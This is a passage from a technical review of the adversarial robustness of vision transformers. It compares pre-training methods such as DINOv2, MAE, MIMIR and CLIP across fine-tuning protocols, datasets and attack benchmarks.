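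They also tried to make a small DINO ViT robust without retraining it, by adversarially training only a new classifier on top. This worked for small bounds but failed for larger ones, where the attacks mixed the features of different classes too thoroughly for the classifier to separate. Another defence, trained on attacks computed in advance against a separate model, averaged 87.3%. However, the test attacks targeted the original, undefended model, so this figure does not measure how well the defence resists attacks aimed at it directly.

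### Recent tests of DINOv2

Later work confirms that DINOv2 has almost no resistance at ordinary bounds. In *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026), PGD with 50 steps and a bound of 3/255 reduced the accuracy of a small DINOv2 ViT on the Pascal VOC photographs from 94.89% to 0.00%. Accuracy under PGD rose to 88.99% when the images were processed before reaching the model, by reducing each colour to a few levels, spreading the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels and blurring the result. Blurring alone gave 88.60%.

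These figures come from attacks on the undefended model. SIA, an attack designed to survive such processing, lowered accuracy to 69.72% with blurring alone and to 79.55% with the full defence. Belousov and colleagues report that the defence also remained effective when the attacker accounted for the colour reduction, but they do not say whether that attack also accounted for the blur. Either way, the gain comes from the processing, since the pre-trained model stayed the same.

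Parmar's comparison of much larger models shows that a lead under one attack may not hold under another. At 1/255, the largest DINOv2 scored 12.12% under PGD and a large MoCo v3 ViT scored 5.98%. Under AutoAttack, the order reversed, with 3.28% for DINOv2 and 3.88% for MoCo v3. Without the normalisation layer, MoCo v3 led by 6.26% to 3.08%. Both models misclassified over 93% of images under AutoAttack.

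### Beyond classification

The advantage of self-supervised models mostly disappears in segmentation, which labels every pixel, and detection, which locates objects. Çağatan and colleagues tested both tasks by adding modules to pre-trained ResNets, which they kept fixed. On Pascal VOC, attacks cut the segmentation scores of all eight models by 73% to 78%. In detecting people under attack, MoCo v3 scored 18.5 and the supervised model scored 18.0. The added modules give an attacker new targets, which may affect robustness more than the pre-training does.

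In a 2024 evaluation, Kowalczuk and colleagues attacked self-supervised encoders on several tasks. They found that adversarial fine-tuning methods tested only on classification made encoders worse at other tasks, both with and without an attack. *Task Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports that attacks aimed at the encoder alone carry over to different tasks, datasets and model sizes, so an attacker does not need to know the task. In the tests by Belousov and colleagues, an attack on DINOv2's features reduced its score for finding pictures of the same landmark from 84.46% to 0.46%.

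### Blur and noise are a different test

Some papers also use "robustness" to mean accuracy on blurred, noisy or badly lit images. The standard benchmark is ImageNet-C, which applies such corruptions to ImageNet photographs. The corruptions are often easy to see, but they aren't designed to mislead a particular model.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that a classifier's decision depends on a weighted sum of d colour values, with weights w, and that each value can change by ε. An attacker chooses the direction of every change to suit its weight and shifts the sum by ε‖w‖₁, the bound times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is ε‖w‖₂, the bound times the square root of the sum of squared weights. When all weights are equally large, the ratio of the two shifts is

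$$\frac{\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1}{\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2}=\sqrt{d}$$

A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the attacker's shift is 388 times as large as the random one. A model can therefore tolerate visible noise and still fail under an attack too small to see.

In Parmar's tests, the largest DINOv2 correctly classified 78.73% of the corrupted images in ImageNet-C and the large MoCo v3 only 48.81%, but MoCo v3 did slightly better under AutoAttack. DINOv2's much larger and more varied training set may account for some of its lead on corrupted images, but it gave the model almost no protection against adversarial attacks.

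## Evidence from experiments that vary fine-tuning

Early comparisons found vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that these comparisons set a ResNet-50 with about 25 million weights against a ViT-B with 86 million, and that the two differed in training data and number of epochs. They compared the ResNet-50 with DeiT-S instead, a transformer of about 22 million weights, and trained both on ImageNet for 100 epochs. These are the accuracies after adversarial training with a one-step attack at 4/255:

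| Model and recipe | Natural accuracy | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, convolutional recipe | 66.77 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| DeiT-S, transformer recipe | 66.50 | 40.32 | 35.50 |
| DeiT-S, convolutional recipe | 59.9 | 31.9 | – |
| ResNet-50, convolutional recipe with GELU | 67.38 | 40.27 | 35.51 |

The transformer's nine-point lead under AutoAttack disappeared when Bai and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50's ReLU activation function with GELU, the smooth function that transformers use. The two training recipes still differed in other ways. When they gave the ResNet-50 the transformer's optimiser, its training collapsed. DeiT-S also trained poorly with its own recipe, reaching only about 4% accuracy under PGD-5 until they phased in the data augmentation over the first ten epochs.

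If both models were trained with the same recipe, the result would therefore depend on which recipe was used. With the convolutional recipe, both reach about 32% accuracy under PGD-100. With the transformer recipe, DeiT-S does better because the ResNet-50 fails to train.

Write A(m, r) for the robust accuracy of model m after recipe r. An experiment with two models and two recipes can measure their interaction:

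$$I=\big[A(m_1,r_1)-A(m_2,r_1)\big]-\big[A(m_1,r_2)-A(m_2,r_2)\big]$$

If changing the recipe helps both models equally, I is zero, and any recipe gives the same difference between them. If I is large, the difference depends on the recipe, which an experiment with a single recipe cannot show. The same holds when m stands for a pre-training method and r for a fine-tuning protocol.

### Forty pre-trained models under three protocols

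The broadest experiment of this kind is *A Guide to Robust Generalization*. It crosses 40 pre-trained models with two losses, classic adversarial training and TRADES, and with three protocols:

- full fine-tuning for 50 epochs
- full fine-tuning for 5 epochs
- a linear probe trained for 50 epochs

The researchers ran all 240 combinations on six small datasets of flowers, pets, cars, aircraft, everyday objects and satellite images. They trained the models with a ten-step attack at 4/255, then tested each one on unaltered images, images with blur, noise and similar corruptions, and under AutoAttack with three kinds of bound. AutoAttack's four attacks seem to alternate from one test image to the next, so that each image is tested against only one of them. If so, the robust accuracies are higher than standard AutoAttack would give.

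The protocols involve less training than their epoch counts suggest, because each epoch contains few updates. With a batch size of 1,042, one epoch takes a single update on the 1,020 flower photographs and seven on the 6,922 car photographs. The model therefore receives 5 to 35 updates in five epochs and 50 to 350 in 50 epochs. By comparison, adversarial fine-tuning of MIMIR on CIFAR-10 took about 39,000 updates.

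To rank the 80 combinations of model and loss within each protocol, the *Guide* uses the Borda score, a method from voting. Each pair of a dataset and a test condition acts as a voter that ranks all combinations by accuracy:

$$B(i)=\sum_{v}\big(m_v-\mathrm{rank}_v(i)\big)$$

Here m_v is the number of ranks that voter v assigns, so last place earns no points. Suppose three voters rank three models. Model A is accurate but not robust, model B is fairly good at everything, and model C gives every image the same label.

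| Model | Unaltered | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Points | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | 0% | 2 + 0 + 0 | 2 |
| B | 60% | 30% | 20% | 1 + 2 + 2 | 5 |
| C | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 + 1 + 1 | 2 |

B correctly ranks first. But C ties with A, because no attack can change an answer that doesn't depend on the image, and the score doesn't measure the size of a lead.

With 30 voters and 80 combinations, the highest possible score is 2,370. After 50 full epochs, a convolutional ConvNeXt-B, pre-trained with labels on ImageNet-22k and fine-tuned with TRADES, ranked first. Its score of 2,281 corresponds to an average place of about fourth. The best adversarially pre-trained model ranked ninth. Under each of the other two protocols, adversarially pre-trained models took the first three places. All the adversarially pre-trained models were trained with labels, so the *Guide* does not test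 adversarial pre-training without labels, such as MIMIR.

The lower places are less reliable. An EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, ranks tenth among the linear probes, although its accuracy averages 1.8% over all datasets and conditions, the same as blind guessing. EVA02-B, a transformer pre-trained to predict hidden patches, averages 27.0% but ranks fourteenth. Attacks presumably reduced the accuracy of many linear probes to almost zero, which put them behind a model that had learned nothing, like C in the example.

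### Adversarial pre-training in matched pairs

The first- and ninth-place models also differ in their pre-training data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of adversarial pre-training. The winning ConvNeXt-B was pre-trained on ImageNet-22k, while all five adversarially pre-trained models used the smaller ImageNet-1K. For each of those five architectures, the *Guide* also includes an ordinary supervised model pre-trained on ImageNet-1K. The next table pairs each adversarially pre-trained model with its supervised counterpart and gives their mean accuracy over all datasets and test conditions, using whichever loss worked better. Each cell lists the adversarially pre-trained model first.

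| Architecture | 50 full epochs | 5 full epochs | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 44.0 / 28.0 | 12.7 / 18.0 | 30.4 / 9.9 |
| ViT-B | 30.9 / 41.7 | 9.5 / 13.9 | 5.8 / 14.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 49.0 / 52.0 | 25.8 / 18.4 | 25.2 / 14.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 55.4 / 54.7 | 11.2 / 21.4 | 11.3 / 18.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 39.3 / 29.6 | 22.0 / 10.9 | 20.6 / 11.6 |

For ConvNeXt-T, adversarial pre-training leads ordinary pre-training by 10.6 points with a linear probe and by 7.4 after five epochs of fine-tuning, but trails by 3.0 after 50. This is probably because long adversarial fine-tuning can build the robustness that an ordinary model lacks at the start, while a linear probe cannot change the model's features. For DeiT-S and ResNet-50, adversarial pre-training still leads after 50 epochs, by 16.0 and 9.7 points respectively. Enough fine-tuning therefore makes adversarial pre-training unnecessary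 for some architectures but not others, although the ranking seems to suggest a general rule.

Mean accuracy can also mislead, because two of the five test conditions involve no attacker and a model that fails under every attack can still reach a mean of 40%. This may explain why, with a linear probe, the ordinary ConvNeXt-B has a higher mean accuracy than its adversarial counterpart, even though the adversarial model ranks well ahead by Borda count.

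Tuning probably distorts the results for the larger models. Each combination received 140 minutes of automatic search for learning rates and related settings, and large models get fewer trials in that time because each run takes longer. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained ViT-B from Singh, Croce and Hein is about six points more robust than their small ViT. But with a linear probe in the *Guide*, their small model averages 30.4% and their ViT-B only 5.8%, which looks more like a failed search than a property of the pre-training. The search also scored settings on a quarter of the validation images, which leaves 63 satellite images for 21 classes.

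### Self-supervised ViTs in the same experiment

Only four of the 40 models are self-supervised on images alone: DINO, the masked autoencoder (MAE) and two sizes of EVA02. EVA02-B did best of the four and came sixth after 50 full epochs, the highest place of any pure transformer. It differs from the MAE model in its architecture and its larger pre-training set, so its lead says little about the objective. The ViT-Bs make a closer comparison because they share an architecture. These are their mean accuracies:

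| Pre-training of the ViT-B | 50 full epochs, TRADES | 50 full epochs, classic | Linear probe, TRADES | Linear probe, classic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, then labels | 50.8 | 19.4 | 23.1 | 19.1 |
| CLIP | 42.8 | 28.5 | 22.0 | 12.8 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-1K | 41.7 | 37.7 | 14.5 | 9.8 |
| MAE | 36.4 | 35.5 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Adversarial, supervised | 30.9 | 25.8 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| DINO | 17.8 | 22.1 | 1.9 | 8.8 |

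MAE beats DINO by 18.6 points with full fine-tuning and TRADES, but trails it by 6.5 points with a linear probe and classic adversarial training. The pattern is similar for natural accuracy, where a masked autoencoder needs full fine-tuning to do well. DINO's 1.9% with full fine-tuning and TRADES is again at chance level, so that run evidently failed.

Changing only the loss has an even larger effect. The CLIP model with additional supervised training ranks first of the six with TRADES and last with classic adversarial training, so a paper that used only one of these losses could have reported either result. TRADES may suit an ordinary pre-trained model better because part of its loss comes from unaltered images, which let the model learn the task even while the attacks succeed.

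In the *Guide*, supervised pre-training also beats MAE with both losses, whereas Xu and colleagues found MAE slightly ahead on ImageNet itself. The *Guide* does not use ImageNet as a target dataset, and its results come from a few thousand training images at most, so they may not carry over to a model fine-tuned on more than a million.

Because 50-epoch runs take a lot of compute, the *Guide* recommends predicting their results using the linear probe with TRADES, which takes less. This works well for ordinary pre-trained models, as the seven with the best mean accuracy under that probe all finish among the top eight after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. It fails for adversarially pre-trained models such as DeiT-S, which ranks second under the probe but twenty-fifth after full fine-tuning.

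The *Guide* also recommends fine-tuning an adversarially pre-trained model with a different loss from the pre-training loss, because this gave the best result on five of the six datasets. But all five models had been pre-trained with classic adversarial training, so the different loss was always TRADES, which did better overall anyway. Even if a different loss had only an even, independent chance of winning on each dataset, it would win on at least five of the six 11% of the time.

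### When fine-tuning starts at the full bound

The *Guide* trains against the full bound of 4/255 from the first update. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the *Guide*, found that starting at the full bound can prevent an ordinary pre-trained model from learning its new task.

At the start of fine-tuning, the new classifier has random weights and the pre-trained features are easy to attack. In ordinary fine-tuning, the classifier quickly learns which features separate the classes. A strong attack changes those features, so the classifier gets almost no usable signal, and the updates meant to make the model resist the attack damage the features the classifier needs. For a Swin transformer with an attack bound of 4/255, validation accuracy did not pass 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech-256, a set of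 everyday objects, until about epoch 25 on photographs of cars, and until after epoch 30 on aircraft.

A late start leaves less time to learn and makes the updates smaller, because the learning rate followed a cosine curve down to zero over 50 epochs and had fallen to about a third of its peak by epoch 30. Ngnawé and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between the delay and the loss of natural accuracy. This does not prove that the delay causes the loss, since a harder task could produce both. Changing the schedule gives more direct evidence.

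Their remedy, epsilon-scheduling, sets the bound in epoch t to

$$\varepsilon(t)=\varepsilon_{\text{target}}\times\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[4pt] 1 & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

with T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37. The model first fine-tunes on unaltered images, then meets gradually stronger attacks, and trains at the full bound from epoch 37. With a target of 4/255, the bound in epoch 20 is 1.28/255. The schedule can also save computation. Training used seven attack steps, or eight passes per image, and the first 12 epochs need only one pass, which cuts the total by about a fifth.

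Ngnawé and colleagues tested the schedule on six ordinary pre-trained models and five datasets. It raised natural accuracy in all 30 combinations at both 4/255 and 8/255. It raised robust accuracy, measured with a ten-step self-adjusting attack, in 21 of 30 combinations at the smaller bound and 28 of 30 at the larger. For two of the six models, both ViT-Bs, these are the robust accuracies at 4/255:

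| Dataset | Fixed bound: supervised | Fixed bound: CLIP | Schedule: supervised | Schedule: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 2.8 | 3.3 | 13.2 | 33.9 |
| Caltech-256 | 41.6 | 15.5 | 41.7 | 46.6 |
| Cars | 4.9 | 3.0 | 19.1 | 58.6 |
| Birds | 15.1 | 3.6 | 23.6 | 35.7 |
| Dogs | 20.0 | 3.3 | 15.7 | 20.9 |
| Mean | 16.9 | 5.7 | 22.7 | 39.1 |

Supervised pre-training beats CLIP on four of five datasets with a fixed bound, leading by 11.2 points on average, but CLIP wins on all five with the schedule, leading by 16.4 points on average. The models, images, loss and number of epochs are the same in both cases. The reversal on cars is even larger for two ConvNeXt networks, where the supervised one leads by 43.2% to 1.6% with a fixed bound and trails by 57.7% to 74.1% with the schedule. But on three of the other datasets, the supervised ConvNeXt leads with both the fixed bound and the schedule.

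The researchers tuned learning rate and weight decay only for the fixed bound and reused those values for the schedule, so the schedule had no advantage from extra learning-rate tuning. However, they chose T₁ and T₂ based on how the Swin transformer behaved on aircraft, one of the 30 combinations tested. On that transformer, AutoAttack gave results for the schedule within about a point of those from the less compute-intensive attack.

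The schedule is no universal improvement. On dogs, it lowered the robust accuracy of all four supervised models at 4/255, by 2.6 to 5.3 points. Ngnawé and colleagues count such cases as gains under a measure they call expected robustness, which averages accuracy over all bounds from zero to the target:

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{target}}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{target}}}A(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

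The supervised ConvNeXt on dogs rises from 50.6% to 53.2% by this measure, but its robust accuracy at the full bound falls from 31.6% to 26.3%. The full-bound figure is the relevant one when attackers can choose the size of the change, because they will choose the full bound.

The details of the schedule also affect robust accuracy. For the Swin transformer on cars, robust accuracy was 48.6% when the bound rose between epochs 5 and 25, compared with 43.2% for the standard schedule. When the bound jumped from zero to 4/255 at epoch 12, the model never recovered, and its robust accuracy was 1.4%.

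### What a fixed schedule does to a comparison

A strong attack at the start of fine-tuning harms adversarially pre-trained models much less, because their features already resist it. A fixed bound therefore favours them. On cars, an adversarially pre-trained ViT-B reached 49.3% with a fixed bound, 44.4 points more than the supervised ViT-B in the table. The gap is 30.2 points when each model uses the schedule that suits it better. Adversarial pre-training still helps a great deal, but about a third of its apparent benefit came from how the supervised model was fine-tuned. The CLIP model fine-tuned with a schedule reached 58.6% on cars and overtook the adversarially pre-trained model there, though not on aircraft or Caltech-256.

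In comparisons of ordinary and adversarial self-supervised pre-training, such as MAE with MIMIR, the adversarial method may do better because it learns better features, or only because it makes the first epochs of fine-tuning less disruptive. Comparisons that use a single fixed fine-tuning schedule cannot separate these explanations. The second advantage matters less if a better schedule would give the ordinary model the same benefit without adversarial pre-training.

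The size of the effect on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet is uncertain. Ngnawé and colleagues used small datasets, on which a delay of 25 epochs takes up half of a short training run. A model that fine-tunes for tens of thousands of updates has more time to recover. None of their six models is a ViT pre-trained on images alone, so the size of the effect for MAE or DINO is also unknown.

### Where the new classifier starts

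Another remedy is to change the classifier's starting weights rather than the bound. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) trains a linear probe on attacked images, then uses it as the starting classifier for full adversarial fine-tuning. The early updates no longer pass through a random classifier, so they should damage the features less.

Starting from an adversarially trained probe gave 2.48 points more robust accuracy on average than starting from an ordinary probe. The ordinary probe still improved on random weights and took much less time than the adversarial one. A study that starts every model from a random classifier therefore loses some robustness, and a comparison can be misleading if one method starts from a trained classifier and the other from a random one.

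The benefit also depends on the pre-training. An adversarial probe needs features that survive an attack, and Ngnawé and colleagues note that it fails badly on ordinary pre-trained models. Using this procedure for every model would seem fair but would mainly help the adversarially pre-trained ones.

The procedure also requires two rounds of adversarial training. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that a one-step attack in the probe stage works about as well as PGD on a dataset of dog breeds. In full fine-tuning, PGD gave slightly more robust models but took more computation. Researchers can therefore save computation in the probe stage without changing the comparison much, but a faster attack in full fine-tuning could reduce one model's robustness more than the other's.

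### Joint training and an undefined "adversarial noise"

In *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, Munia, Nayla and colleagues (2026) compared joint training, which minimises the sum of the self-supervised and supervised losses, with pre-training followed by fine-tuning. They tried eight self-supervised methods and report that joint training often makes models more robust to "adversarial noise" on CIFAR-10.

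For MAE, the only one of the eight with a ViT in this test, the accuracies were as follows:

| Training | Unaltered images | Noise strength 0.1 | Noise strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, then linear probe | 59.20 | 57.23 | 22.85 |
| Joint training | 83.41 | 78.60 | 27.11 |

The paper gives the strength of the noise but no attack, bound or number of steps. If 0.1 were the usual bound on a colour scale from 0 to 1, it would equal 25.5/255, three times the standard bound for CIFAR-10. PGD at a third of that size makes ordinary models get almost every answer wrong, yet the separately pre-trained MAE loses only two points. The noise is therefore probably random, or an attack far weaker than PGD. In a related test on judging image quality, the "adversarial" change affects one or two pixels.

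Besides changing the order of training, joint training uses the labels to train the whole encoder, whereas the separately pre-trained encoder gets only a linear probe. Training the encoder on labels probably accounts for much of the 24-point gap on unaltered images. The jointly trained model also loses more to the weaker noise, 4.8 points against 2.0. The experiment does not establish whether joint training makes a ViT more robust to adversarial attacks. One way to test this would be to fine-tune the whole separately pre-trained encoder, train both versions on attacked images and measure their robustness with AutoAttack.

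### Shared and separately tuned protocols

Fine-tuning every pre-trained model with the same protocol shows which model does best under that protocol. This is a fair comparison for someone who must use that protocol, for example because they can train for only five epochs or have to keep the encoder fixed. It also works well for isolating a small change in pre-training, provided that the change does not alter which protocol works best. The *Guide* and the epsilon-scheduling experiments give several cases in which a change in pre-training does alter the best protocol.

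Tuning the protocol separately for each model estimates a different quantity, the gap between the best results that the models can reach:

$$D_{\text{tuned}}=\max_r A(m_1,r)-\max_r A(m_2,r)$$

On cars, the supervised ViT-B leads the CLIP ViT-B by 1.9 points when both use the same fixed bound. When each model uses the better of the two schedules, CLIP leads by 39.5 points. The second comparison is fairer for someone who wants the most robust classifier and can choose how to train it.

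Tuning models separately is fair only if the searches are comparable and each covers the settings that matter for its model. The *Guide* tuned the learning rates of every model but kept the perturbation bound fixed, so ordinary models could not start with a smaller bound, even if they needed to. It also set the same time limit for every model, which allowed more trials for small models than for large ones. Equal numbers of trials would have removed that difference but given the large models more computation.

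A claim that one pre-training objective produces more robust ViTs than another is most convincing if it holds both when the models share a fine-tuning protocol and when each uses the protocol that suits it best. MIMIR's lead over MAE was measured under shared protocols. On ImageNet, that lead was less than a fifth of the improvement MIMIR gained from changes to fine-tuning. If those changes improved MAE's result by a fifth more than they improved MIMIR's, the lead would disappear.

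## Evidence across datasets: CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet

According to timings by Xu and colleagues, ten-step adversarial training of a ViT-S takes about 15 times as long on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. Researchers therefore try most ideas on small images first, but the ranking of methods may change on large ones. When Çağatan and colleagues trained only linear probes on top of released models and attacked them, the same models ranked differently on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

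### What changes along with the dataset

Besides having more classes and a smaller usual bound, ImageNet has 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and each image has 49 times as many colour values. Researchers also adjust the training to suit the dataset. Xu and colleagues used these settings for MIMIR:

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch size in pixels | 2 × 2 | 4 × 4 | 16 × 16 |
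| Patches per image | 256 | 256 | 196 |
| Colour values per patch | 12 | 48 | 768 |
| Attack steps in fine-tuning | 10 | 10 | 1 to 3 |
| Update steps in 100 epochs of fine-tuning | 39,000 | 39,000 | 125,000 |
| Distortion of fine-tuning images | Crops and flips | Crops and flips | Much stronger |
| Generated images | 5 million | 1 million | None |

Any of these differences could change which of two methods does better. If one method does better than another on CIFAR-10 but worse on ImageNet, the number of images is only one possible reason.

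The masking task also changes across the datasets because the patches differ in size. Each image has a similar number of patches on all three datasets, so hiding 75% of them leaves a similar pattern of gaps. A hidden patch on CIFAR-10 has only four pixels, which often resemble the pixels next to them, while one on ImageNet has 256 pixels and can contain an entire eye or wheel. An MAE may need to learn more about objects to fill the larger gaps.

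### Patch size

Xu and colleagues tested three patch sizes on CIFAR-10 using a ViT-S pre-trained with MIMIR. The number of visible patches is based on the assumption that they always hid 75% of the patches.

| Patch size | Patches | Visible in pre-training | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 256 | 64 | 88.11 | 56.63 |
| 4 × 4 | 64 | 16 | 84.40 | 51.08 |
| 8 × 8 | 16 | 4 | 77.57 | 34.60 |

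Robust accuracy falls by 22 points from the smallest patches to the largest. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of this drop, because the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack also falls, from 64% to 45%. With 8 × 8 patches, the pre-trained model is barely better under PGD than the same paper's end-to-end model. The end-to-end model scored 32.84%, presumably with 2 × 2 patches.

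The test doesn't show whether large patches harm pre-training or the classifier. Restoring an image from four visible patches is a very different task from restoring it from 64, and a ViT with only 16 patches also has less detail for classification. Training end-to-end models at each patch size would separate the two effects.

Increasing the patch size from 2 × 2 to 4 × 4 lowers ViT-S's accuracy under PGD by 5.55 points, more than twice MIMIR's 2.44-point lead over MAE with the same model and attack. Comparing CIFAR-10 results from two papers that use different patch sizes therefore cannot show which pre-training objective is better.

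The 2 × 2 patches that work best on CIFAR-10 require too much computation for an ordinary ViT on ImageNet. A 224 × 224 image contains 12,544 patches of that size, and attention would need 4,096 times as many comparisons as with 16 × 16 patches.

### Generated images

Xu and colleagues used generated images in their experiments on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but they do not specify whether they used them in pre-training, fine-tuning or both, or whether the end-to-end and MAE models were also trained on them. If all models were, the comparisons are fair, but the results apply to training with millions of extra images rather than with CIFAR-10's 50,000 alone. If only the MIMIR models were, the extra data explains part of their lead.

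Training on generated images can have a larger effect than changing the pre-training objective. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports new results on CIFAR-10 alongside earlier ones. All the models in the next table had ten-step adversarial training. WRN stands for WideResNet, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/2 is a ViT-B with 2 × 2 patches.

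| Model | Generated images | Epochs | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 200 | 55.27 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 63.35 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 800 | 63.96 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 67.31 |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 70.69 |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 500 | 66.41 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 2,000 | 71.31 |

Adding the first million generated images coincides with a gain of about eight points, but the network and the number of epochs also change between those two rows. Doubling the epochs with the same million images adds only 0.61 points, so training length is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

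The ViT results cast doubt on the end-to-end baseline in the MIMIR paper. Huang and colleagues mention pre-trained starting weights only for ImageNet, so their CIFAR-10 ViTs presumably started from random weights. One of them reached 66.41%, compared with 26.17% for Xu and colleagues' end-to-end ViT-S and 54.55% for their ViT-B pre-trained with MIMIR. A ViT can evidently become robust on CIFAR-10 without self-supervised pre-training.

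Huang and colleagues' training took more computation, however. If an epoch covers 50,000 images, as is usual in this work, their 500 epochs amount to 5,500 full passes per real image, compared with 3,300 for Xu and colleagues' end-to-end schedule and about 1,500 for MIMIR with fine-tuning. Longer training alone probably does not explain a gap of 40 points between the two end-to-end models. The larger network is not enough either, because Mo and colleagues got less than 30% from a ViT-B without pre-training. The TRADES loss is also not enough, because Xu and colleagues' end-to-end model used it and scored 24.90%. The remaining possible explanations are the generated images, the optimiser and the other training settings. Huang and colleagues used Lion, a newer optimiser, with much stronger weight decay. The fairest test of MIMIR on CIFAR-10 would be to pre-train with it and then apply this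 stronger recipe, which Xu and colleagues did not try.

On Tiny-ImageNet, MIMIR also trails a convolutional network. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) lists 31.3% accuracy under AutoAttack for a WideResNet trained with a million generated images. Xu and colleagues' MIMIR-trained ViT-S, apparently with access to the same generated images, scored 26.44% under PGD, which is usually the easier test.

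### Data, model size and compute together

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how these factors combine on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted the loss under attack with

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the number of images grows. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images. Both B and E are lower when the generated images are more realistic.

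A larger network therefore helps little if the second term dominates, and more images help little if the first does. With realistic images, the best use of 100 times as much compute is a network about 9 times as large, trained on 11 times as many images. With the least realistic images tested, it is a network about 29 times as large, trained on 3.5 times as many images.

Xu and colleagues' results loosely fit this pattern. Replacing ViT-S with ViT-B, which has four times as many weights, raised MIMIR's accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.37 points on CIFAR-10 and by 8.18 points on ImageNet. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy under PGD fell by about a point. Larger models seem to need more data than the small datasets provide, so a ranking of pre-training methods for ViT-S may not hold for ViT-B.

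Bartoldson and colleagues' best network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and their formula predicts a limit near 90%. They asked three members of their team and GPT-4 to label the 2,629 attacked images that fooled this network. By their criterion, 727 of these images no longer clearly showed the original object. If people correctly classified all the attacked images that did not fool the network, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. On 32 × 32 images, a change of 8/255 is evidently enough to make some objects look like others. The corresponding limit for ImageNet at 4/255 is unknown, so a one-point gain may be harder on one dataset than on the other. Bartoldson and colleagues also left open whether their formula holds for ViTs on ImageNet.

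The formula suggests that pre-training will help less when data is plentiful. If pre-training mainly makes up for missing images, it reduces the second term, which is already small when the model has tens of millions of images. Huang and colleagues provide an indirect test. Their method, diffusion representation alignment, is not pre-training, but it also gives a classifier knowledge from a model trained to restore images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and their method adds a term to adversarial training that pulls the classifier's features towards those of a frozen diffusion model:

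$$L = L_{\text{adv}} - \lambda\,\cos\big(g(h(x')),\,d(x)\big)$$

Here h(x′) is the classifier's feature vector for the attacked image, g is a small network that converts it to the right format, and d(x) is the diffusion model's feature vector for the original image with a little noise added. They set λ to 1.2. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Model and data | Without alignment | With alignment | Gain |
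|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10, no generated images | 55.27 | 57.71 | 2.44 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10, 1 million | 63.35 | 64.09 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10, 20 million | 67.31 | 67.86 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2, 20 million | 66.41 | 67.68 | 1.27 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2, 50 million | 71.31 | 72.03 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B from random weights | 48.06 | 50.24 | 2.18 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B from DINOv3 | 51.62 | 52.95 | 1.33 |
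| ImageNet, ViT-B from DINOv3, 4 million | 54.88 | 55.53 | 0.65 |

On both datasets, the gain shrinks as the model gets more data or better initial weights. For a ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet, it shrinks only slightly, from 2.37 points without generated images to 2.08 with them. MIMIR's lead over MAE could also shrink under a stronger training recipe.

### Where the pre-training images come from

The phrase "CIFAR-10 results" refers to two different kinds of experiment in these papers. Xu and colleagues pre-train on CIFAR-10 and fine-tune on the same images. Mo and colleagues, and later Jin and colleagues, start from a ViT that someone else pre-trained on ImageNet and use CIFAR-10 only for adversarial fine-tuning.

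Pre-training on CIFAR-10 itself tests whether an objective helps a model learn more from a fixed set of images, while starting from ImageNet weights tests whether what the model learned from other, larger images transfers. An objective could therefore do well in one experiment and poorly in the other. The reversal between masked prediction and DINO that El-Nouby and colleagues found for natural accuracy shows how much the pre-training images can matter.

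Jin and colleagues propose a new term for the adversarial training loss, and their ViTs trained without it serve as ordinary baselines. To suit CIFAR-10, they reduced the patches of a ViT-B and a DeiT-S (the same size as ViT-S) from 16 × 16 to 4 × 4 pixels. After 40 epochs of adversarial training, the ViT-B scored 48.33% under AutoAttack and the DeiT-S scored 47.26%.

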